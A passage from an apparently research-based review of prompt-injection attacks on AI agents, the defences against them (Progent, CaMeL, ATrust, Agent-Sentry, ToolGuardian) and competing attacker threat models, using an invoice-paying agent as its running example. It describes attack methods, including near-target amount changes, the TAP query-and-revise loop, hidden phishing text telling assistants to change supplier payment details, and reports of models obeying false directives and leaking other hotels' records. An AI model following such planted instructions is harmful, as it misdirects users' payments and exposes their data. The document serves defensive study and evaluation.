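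Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on Progent, the policy checker that had done poorly against false evidence in earlier tests. Progent's checks are ordinary code, but in the version they tested, a language model wrote the policy and could widen it after reading tool results. The attack targeted that model by describing the harmful action as a routine step that already had approval. Under Mellafe Zuvic's rule, a policy that a model can widen isn't reliably protected from the attacker.

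The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that also generated Progent's policies. The team used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, paired each with every attack in its suite, and ran the whole study three times.

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
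| Attack success, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average task completion under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one, probably because the milder wording meant to influence the policy model was also less likely to influence the agent. The low success rate could therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defence. The workspace suite doesn't test Progent's defence, because the small model ignored the planted text there even without one. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

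The study is a useful first independent check, but it covers only one defence, one weak model and one attack template. It didn't test CaMeL or FIDES, whose plans and labels would need different attacks. It also didn't test an attack that uses only actions the policy already allows, such as overpaying a listed supplier. A correct policy checker would let such an attack through, so repeating the study with a stronger attacker of the same kind wouldn't measure that risk. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, though they call the result preliminary.

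### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

The mechanisms that protect the agent's choice of action are least useful when a user wants the agent to choose its next action from what it reads. Costa and colleagues define the difference precisely. Let S(d) be the set of sequences of tool calls, each with a final answer, that complete a task when the agent's data is d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to S(d) for every possible d:

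⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅

"Send my three latest emails to Bob" is data-independent, because the same calls work whatever the emails contain. "If one of those emails asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar" is data-dependent, because the right calls depend on the emails' contents. A program with a branch can handle the calendar request, but not a request to follow the setup instructions in a README, because the planning model would need those instructions in advance.

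Benchmarks may understate how often this happens in practice. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 78 papers on attacks and defences and found that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's prompt specifies completely. A defence that blocks all other input loses little on such tasks, so its completion rate is higher than it would be in ordinary use.

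The criticism applies to some parts of AgentDojo more than others. Costa and colleagues classify only 5% of its workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data-dependent, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. An average over the whole benchmark therefore doesn't show how these defences perform on data-dependent tasks, where they are weakest.

AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of 60 shopping, daily life and GitHub tasks, often requires the agent to follow harmless instructions that it finds during a task. On it, CaMeL completed none of the harmless tasks with any of Zhang and Lu's five models. No attack succeeded either, but that means little when the agent completed no tasks.

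Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentPI, with five kinds of task that depend on what the agent reads. None of the eight defences they tested combined strong protection, useful work and low delay. Some defences that control the agent's actions took up to three times as much computation, while others refused so early that the agent was unusable for complex tasks.

CaMeL's answer to such tasks is to ask the user for approval. This makes the user part of the trusted computing base, and an attacker can exploit that by causing repeated requests. If a reviewer independently misses one harmful request in ten, the chance that at least one of n requests gets through is

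1 − 0.9ⁿ

That is 27% for three requests and 93% for 25. Similarly, in a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues with a reviewer who never tired and no other defence, an agent under the attacker's full control eventually got a severe action approved in 92.6% of episodes. They propose refusing all requests after a fixed number, which limits the risk but also blocks legitimate tasks that need more approvals.

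### Letting evidence in step by step

Zhang and Lu's ATrust tries to keep such tasks possible by deciding, after each tool call, which parts of the result the agent may use. At first, it trusts only the user's request. A small trained model then divides each result into segments and marks each as related or unrelated to the task, based on the request and the evidence already accepted. Related segments join the trusted evidence. For example, if the task requires logging in to a website, a verification code in the inbox becomes relevant, while the other emails are excluded.

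On AgentDyn with GPT-4o, this worked much better than the alternatives:

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 55.5% | 53.3% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT | 0.8% | 27.1% | 30.0% |
| ATrust | 4.4% | 61.1% | 63.3% |

The agent completed more tasks with ATrust than with no defence, perhaps because it had less irrelevant text to read. But the difference on harmless tasks was six out of 60, so it may not be reliable.

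ATrust can't guarantee security because it relies on the trained model's judgement. Zhang and Lu tested this with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. ATrust had cut attack success from 50.2% to 3.6%, but the rate rose to 12.1% when they added one sentence to each attack claiming that the information sources were trusted and useful. ATrust also selects for relevance rather than truth. A false account number on an invoice is just as relevant to the task as the real one, so the invoice agent would still need its payment limits.

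*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) instead learns normal behaviour from an agent's past legitimate runs. The system compares each proposed action, including where its arguments came from, with patterns in those runs. If the comparison is inconclusive, the system checks sensitive values against a list of known values from trusted sources, and a language model judges the remaining cases. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn together, it blocked 94.3% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of harmless runs.

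These are good results for a system that needs no handwritten policy, but they don't guarantee protection, since about one successful attack in 18 got through. Agent-Sentry also relies partly on the agent's own reports of where each argument came from, which a hijacked agent could falsify, although Sequeira and colleagues don't treat those reports as sufficient on their own. They exclude ambiguous requests, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices, and the invoice agent receives a request much like that every morning.

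## Is an attacker limited to observations the right one to assume?

The invoice agent can lose at most $15,000 a day to an attacker who can only send it email. That limit no longer holds if the attacker also wrote the program that sends the payments. Researchers disagree about whether to assume that attackers control only what the agent observes. Some think this describes most real attackers. Others say it leaves out hostile tools and users, or that papers assume the attacker knows things few outsiders would. Still others would assume from the start that the attacker already controls the agent.

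### Most outsiders can only publish or send something

Almost anyone can publish a web page or send an email, but very few people can edit a company's system prompt. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that a website's owners, its contributors and hostile outsiders can all embed instructions in its pages. None of them needs an account with the company that runs the agent.

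The assumption also makes experiments easier to interpret. If a researcher changes only one observation, any difference in the agent's behaviour probably comes from that change. If the attacker could also alter the payment tool, it would be hard to tell whether the model or the tool caused a wrong payment. Gong and colleagues also run each task without the attack, and don't count errors the agent makes anyway. Chance can still play a part, because two of their seven models couldn't run at the setting that minimises randomness.

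Google searched for such attackers in Common Crawl, an archive of the public web whose monthly snapshots contain 2 to 3 billion pages each. A program first looked for common injection phrases. Google then used its Gemini model to filter out matches that didn't seem out of place, and people checked the rest. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as those in articles about prompt injection.

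The rest included pranks that told an assistant to change its tone, attempts to make assistants promote a business, and text to keep agents away from a site. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to make an agent delete the user's files. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many there were, so the absolute increase is unknown.

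Google described the activity as having "limited sophistication". The security company Forcepoint ran its own search at about the same time. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling.

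These results support the assumption less than they seem to. Google searched for well-known phrases, so it would have missed a page that merely states something false. Skilled attackers are also more likely to avoid those phrases, so a search like this tends to find crude attacks even if subtler ones exist. Common Crawl omits most social media and all private email. Because Google searched only web pages, the scan shows that some attackers write them, but it can't show that hostile tool makers are rarer.

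Later reports describe attackers with the same kind of access and more definite aims. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for this purpose. In October, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the security company Barracuda described phishing emails with a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. In one example, which closely resembles the invoice agent's problem, hidden text in an invoice email instructed the assistant to list a false urgent action, a change to a supplier's payment details. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the phishing campaign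 was.

Even outsiders differ in what they can write. ilsoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* covers a study of more than 217 million web server responses, which found nearly 8,000 sites with text addressed to AI systems in their headers, the technical fields that accompany a page. A site's administrator can add such a field, but someone who only leaves a comment generally can't.

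Some outsiders can also do more than publish. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes how a website can place a file where a coding agent will treat it as standing instructions.

### Tools, insiders and users can be hostile too

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes an attacker who writes the code of one or more of the agent's tools. Such a tool can work as described and still cause harm, perhaps only on certain inputs. It might send private files to the attacker or change data without the user asking it to. Two tools may also cause harm together, one by reading a secret and the other by sending it out.

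This attacker can cause damage without manipulating the model. The model makes a sensible tool call, the permission check approves it, and the damage happens while the tool runs. The permission bound doesn't protect against this because it assumes that each tool does only what its permission describes.

ToolGuardian vets tools before an operator admits them. It can use four kinds of evidence: the tool's description, its requests to the operating system, its effects in a trial run, and its source code. Fixed logical rules turn this evidence into a decision. Ravindran and Deochake tested it on eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions of real open-source tools. The malicious versions kept the original tools' descriptions.

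Given everything except the source code, the rules classified 88% of the 16 tools correctly. Their F1 score, which combines the share of malicious tools caught with the share of rejections that were right, was 0.86. If every decision was a yes or no, these figures mean that ToolGuardian rejected six of the eight malicious tools and admitted all the harmless ones. Adding the source code exposed more risky behaviour but also led the rules to reject more harmless tools.

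ToolGuardian also checks individual calls once a tool is in use, and it judged all 20 test scenarios correctly. A set of conventional hand-written checks and a language model given the same facts also judged all 20 correctly, which suggests that the scenarios were too easy to show differences between the methods.

Podala Narasimha (2026) takes a wider view in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a security framework for agents that manage Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many machines. It lists five sources of harm, which may combine:

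- Content injection, in which the attacker writes something the agent will read, such as a line in a log.
- A malicious or compromised tool server, whose owner can change its descriptions or responses at any time.
- Malicious generated code, which the agent writes and runs under the attacker's influence.
- A low-privilege insider, who uses the agent to exceed their own authority.
- Benign failure, in which there is no attacker and the harm comes from a model error or a runaway loop.

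Only content injection describes the observation-only attacker's own access. Malicious generated code is something that attacker might achieve through the agent.

The longer list leads to protections that a designer who considered only strangers' text might miss. To guard against insiders, for example, the framework has the agent present both the user's authority and its own, so a tool server allows only actions that both are permitted to take. A threat model that trusts the user gives no reason to add this check. The framework also limits the rate of actions, which helps with runaway loops.

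Vendors' definitions can also be broad. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says the attacker injects instructions into "the data or tools" that the model uses.

Defenders of the narrower assumption can reply that these attackers call for different protections. An operator chooses the agent's tools and can inspect or refuse them, but an email assistant that refused all mail from strangers would be of little use. A hostile tool would also make many experiments uninformative. If a tool can copy the customer list by itself, there is little point in testing whether text on a web page can get the agent to send it.

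The wider threat models also have to assume that the attacker doesn't control some components. Ravindran and Deochake trust the operating system's core, the model's weights and their own enforcement program. Podala Narasimha trusts the policy engines, the gateway through which tool calls pass and the service that checks identities, so an insider who administers the policy engine could defeat the framework. Neither paper shows how common hostile tools are, because Ravindran and Deochake made the hostile tools they used and Podala Narasimha reports no measurements.

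The objection still applies when readers interpret a result too broadly. For example, a company might assume that a low attack success rate applies to its outside tool servers. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) reduces this risk by listing its exclusions, which include hostile users, poisoned tool descriptions and attacks that persist across sessions.

### Published attackers may know too much

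An attacker can be limited to one text field and still have unrealistic help in deciding what to write there. Gong and colleagues are unusually open about this in their benchmark, NTBench, which tests "near-target" attacks. These aim for a result that closely resembles the correct one. For example, if a user asks a banking agent to set up a recurring payment of 50.0, a near-target attack changes the amount to 51.0 and leaves the payee and date alone. A more conventional attack tells the agent to change the user's password.

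A language model writes the near-target attacks. It receives the user's request, the content around the attacker's text, a correct result and the criteria for a valid attack. For agent tasks, it also receives the tool descriptions and relevant facts about the starting state. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that this is more information than the request alone.

The tests covered seven models, with three attacks per task, and a task counted as compromised if any of the three worked. On language tasks, such as answering questions from a document, near-target attacks had higher success rates than conventional ones, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points when they aimed for a near-correct error and by 1.7 to 17.3 points when they aimed for a harmful result. Conventional attacks compromised 3.2% of tasks for Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, but near-target attacks compromised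 36.7% when they aimed for an error and 18.4% when they aimed for harm. Near-target attacks also had higher overall success rates on every model in the agent tests.

A good score against irrelevant demands therefore doesn't show that a model will resist a subtle change. But the conventional attacks came from a general pool, while the near-target attacks were written for the task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of aiming close to the right answer from the effect of knowing the task.

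The benchmark also guarantees that the model receives the attacker's text, because Gong and colleagues exclude places that the agent never reads. A real attacker has to hope that the agent opens the page. If r is the probability that an agent reads the text during a task, and s is the probability that the attack then succeeds, the overall probability is

r × s

Benchmarks normally set r, the share of tasks in which the agent reads the attacker's page, to 1. Suppose instead that r is one in 200 and that s, the attack's success rate once the agent reads the page, is 40%. The attack then succeeds in 0.2% of tasks. That is still 200 successes in 100,000 tasks, so a low overall rate isn't necessarily reassuring.

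Other parts of NTBench make the attacker weaker than a real one might be. The attacks are fixed in advance, aren't adapted to each model, and contain no wording designed to get past the model's defences. The success rates could therefore overestimate or underestimate what would happen outside the benchmark.

How realistic the extra knowledge is depends on the attacker. A stranger who comments on a software project usually doesn't know what its programmers will ask their agents to do. But the supplier who bills for 120 boxes knows that the invoice agent pays bills and that the correct amount is $3,000. That supplier can plan a near-target attack without information from a benchmark.

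### How knowledge and adaptation affect success

People who assume a well-informed attacker often cite the old rule that a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, June 2026) follows this rule and gives the attacker full knowledge of the agent's design. It varies the attacker's access to the model and knowledge of the user's task separately, so readers can see how much each matters.

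They compared two automated methods on 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. One method, GCG, needs the model's weights. It calculates which small changes to the text would make the model more likely to agree to the attacker's request, tries them and keeps the best. The other, TAP, only needs to query the model:

1. An attacking model writes several versions of the planted text.
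2. The agent runs with each version.
3. Another model scores how far the agent went along with the attacker.
4. The attacking model sees the scores, the agent's replies and its tool calls, and revises the most promising versions.

On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, GCG, which requires access to the weights, succeeded in 24.1% of attempts, while TAP, which doesn't, succeeded in 45.2%. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to GCG's instability with a reasonable amount of computing power. This comparison of two search methods is little evidence about the value of the weights, since an attacker who has them could also run TAP.

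Attacks developed on a set of sample tasks, without knowledge of the user's actual task, did as well as or better than attacks made for a single task. Hofer and colleagues attribute this partly to the agent's context, which usually already contains the details the attacker lacks, such as how to call a tool. The planted text therefore only has to make the model use them.

This weakens the complaint that papers assume the attacker knows too much, but only for some attacks. The attacker in Hofer and colleagues' work wants an action, such as sending a particular email, that is the same whatever the user asked for. An attacker who wants to change a payment from 50.0 to 51.0 has to know or guess that the agent will make that payment.

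Being able to test attacks on the target model mattered a great deal. Attacks that GCG developed on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5, but when TAP could query GPT-5 directly, about 5% of its attempts succeeded. Hofer and colleagues also report that in 30% of GPT-5 cases, at least one of four attempts succeeded. If 5% of attempts succeed, four attempts per case can produce a success in at most 20% of cases, so the two figures probably reflect different versions of the attack or different ways of counting.

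TAP gets more feedback than an attacker who emails a stranger's assistant and never sees the result. But an attacker who knows which model the assistant uses can often pay for access to that model and practise on a private copy of the agent.

Shaw's September study contrasts the adaptive attacker with a static one, who knows the tools but not the defence. Against GPT-5.6 Terra with no defence, one of 43 attacks succeeded (2.3%). With so few attacks, the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 12%. Shaw warns against treating a low success rate for static attacks as evidence of robustness, and cites an earlier study in which adaptive attacks broke eight defences with success rates above 50%.

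| What the attacker had | Target | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, used through GCG | Qwen3-4B | 24.1% |
| Queries to the model, with revision after each result | Qwen3-4B | 45.2% |
| Queries to the model, with revision after each result | GPT-5 | About 5% |
| Knowledge of the tools, with no revision | GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.3% |

The last row comes from Shaw's own scenarios, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. In Hofer and colleagues' results, the choice of target mattered more than the choice of attack method.

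Scoring errors can make more difference than either. Shaw audited a benchmark that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the agent was using it for the user's task. By that rule, the agents failed in 21.7% of 258 runs. When Shaw checked what the agents had asked the tools to do, the rate was 1.2%, or three runs. In the original benchmark, 39 of the 43 attack texts had never reached the agent. The reported attack success rate against one open model fell from 62.8% to zero after the corrections, although the model had read the planted text in 41 of the 43 cases.

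### Assuming that the attacker controls the agent

Baig and colleagues think that people designing permissions shouldn't need any of these success rates. They assume that the attacker fully controls which tools the agent calls and what it asks them to do, and they require the system to protect the data anyway. Podala Narasimha makes the same assumption, writing "we grant the attacker the agent". A system that protects the data under this assumption does so whether the attacker got in through an email, a hostile user or a false claim.

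Baig and colleagues' own tests show why they don't want to rely on the model. They tried two kinds of obvious injection on agents that could read several hotels' records. One was a false system directive in the user's message, and the other was an instruction in the data that a tool returned. In the version where the agent could name any hotel its login covered, it disclosed another hotel's data at these rates:

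| Model | False directive in the user's message | Instruction in returned data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Three GPT-5.6 models | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

GPT-5.4 mini followed every false directive in the user's message, but a test limited to observations would have found nothing wrong with it. A company could also get a very different result by switching providers or model versions, even if its own code stayed the same.

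An older version of this argument comes from research on images. Many papers in the 2010s studied adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters so that a classifier mislabels them. The usual rule allowed the attacker to change every pixel, but only very slightly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) objected that researchers had rarely connected this rule to a real attacker. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign or knock it over instead of altering it invisibly. The rule was convenient because researchers could state it exactly and compare results, but a defence that worked under it might do nothing against an easier attack.

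The observation-only assumption has a better basis, since people who send emails can't edit the recipient's system prompt. The criticism applies more to some of the details, such as giving the attacker's text a single designated slot or allowing exactly three attempts. These limits make a benchmark easier to run, but real attackers don't have to follow them.

Assuming that the attacker controls the agent avoids such details, but it works only for harms that the system can forbid. Baig and colleagues' formal goal is that every record the agent receives belongs to a hotel that the user's login covers. They acknowledge that this doesn't confine the agent to the one hotel intended for the session. The system therefore met its goal even in the 26 trials where an agent read another hotel's records under a pretext, though the test counted each read as a leak.

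Podala Narasimha's example policy has a similar gap. It stops an agent from deleting a program or reducing its running copies to zero, but it would still allow the agent to go from 50 copies to one, which could make a busy service almost as useless.

Designers can respond by restricting what the agent is permitted to do. Removing the hotel's name from the tool, as Baig and colleagues did, stops the agent from asking for another hotel, as long as it can't rewrite its own scope. But a manager who needs to compare two hotels then has to open a separate session for each. A standing instruction not to read other hotels' data produced no leaks in 33 trials, but the true leak rate could still be as high as 10%, and the instruction works only if the model obeys it.

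Some harms remain however strict the permissions are. An agent that may schedule payments can schedule one for 51.0, and an agent that may write to its owner can tell the owner something false. For these, how often the model goes wrong still matters. If p is the probability that an attack takes control of the agent, and H is the most harm that the permissions allow, then

expected harm from one attack ≤ p × H

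Assuming that the attacker controls the agent means setting p to 1. If H is $15,000 and p is 2%, an invented figure, the invoice company's expected loss from one attack is at most $300. This is little reassurance against a persistent attacker, because if each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 50 will succeed about 92% of the time.

Setting p to 1 is therefore close to realistic for an attacker who can keep sending emails, but too pessimistic for one who gets a single try.

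### Choosing an assumption for the purpose

The observation-only attacker is usually the best choice for measuring a model, because the experimenter can change one piece of text and see what follows. Researchers should report what the attacker knew, how many attempts it had and whether it could revise them. Running the same test with and without giving the attacker the user's exact request would show how much a near-target attack's success depends on knowing that request. Shaw's audit shows that researchers should also confirm that the text reached the agent. Baig and colleagues found large differences between GPT versions, so researchers shouldn't assume that a result for one version holds for the next.

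When designing permissions, it makes more sense to assume that the attacker controls the agent. The designer can then ask what the permitted actions could do together, without estimating how often anyone will persuade the model. For the invoice agent, this leads to the payment limits, the list of accounts and the check against the ledger. It also covers mistakes made without an attacker, because a payment limit applies regardless of why the agent requested the payment. The people who measure the model still have to assess the risks this approach doesn't cover, such as false statements to the owner.

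Someone who certifies a deployment has to find out who can write to each part of the system. If the invoice company wrote all its own tools and only the owner can give the agent tasks, it is reasonable to test the model against an attacker who controls only observations and to check the limits assuming full control. If the company adds an outside supplier's program for reading PDF invoices, the certifier also has to consider a hostile tool. Running that program without network access or payment credentials would limit what it could do by itself, but it could still return a false amount from a genuine invoice. If employees can also ask the agent to make payments, the certifier has to consider insiders too and check whether the agent uses each employee's authority or the owner's.

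A certificate therefore has to list the tools, users and model version it covers. Tool servers can change their descriptions and responses after the inspection, and vendors replace models regularly, so some of these details may be out of date within months.
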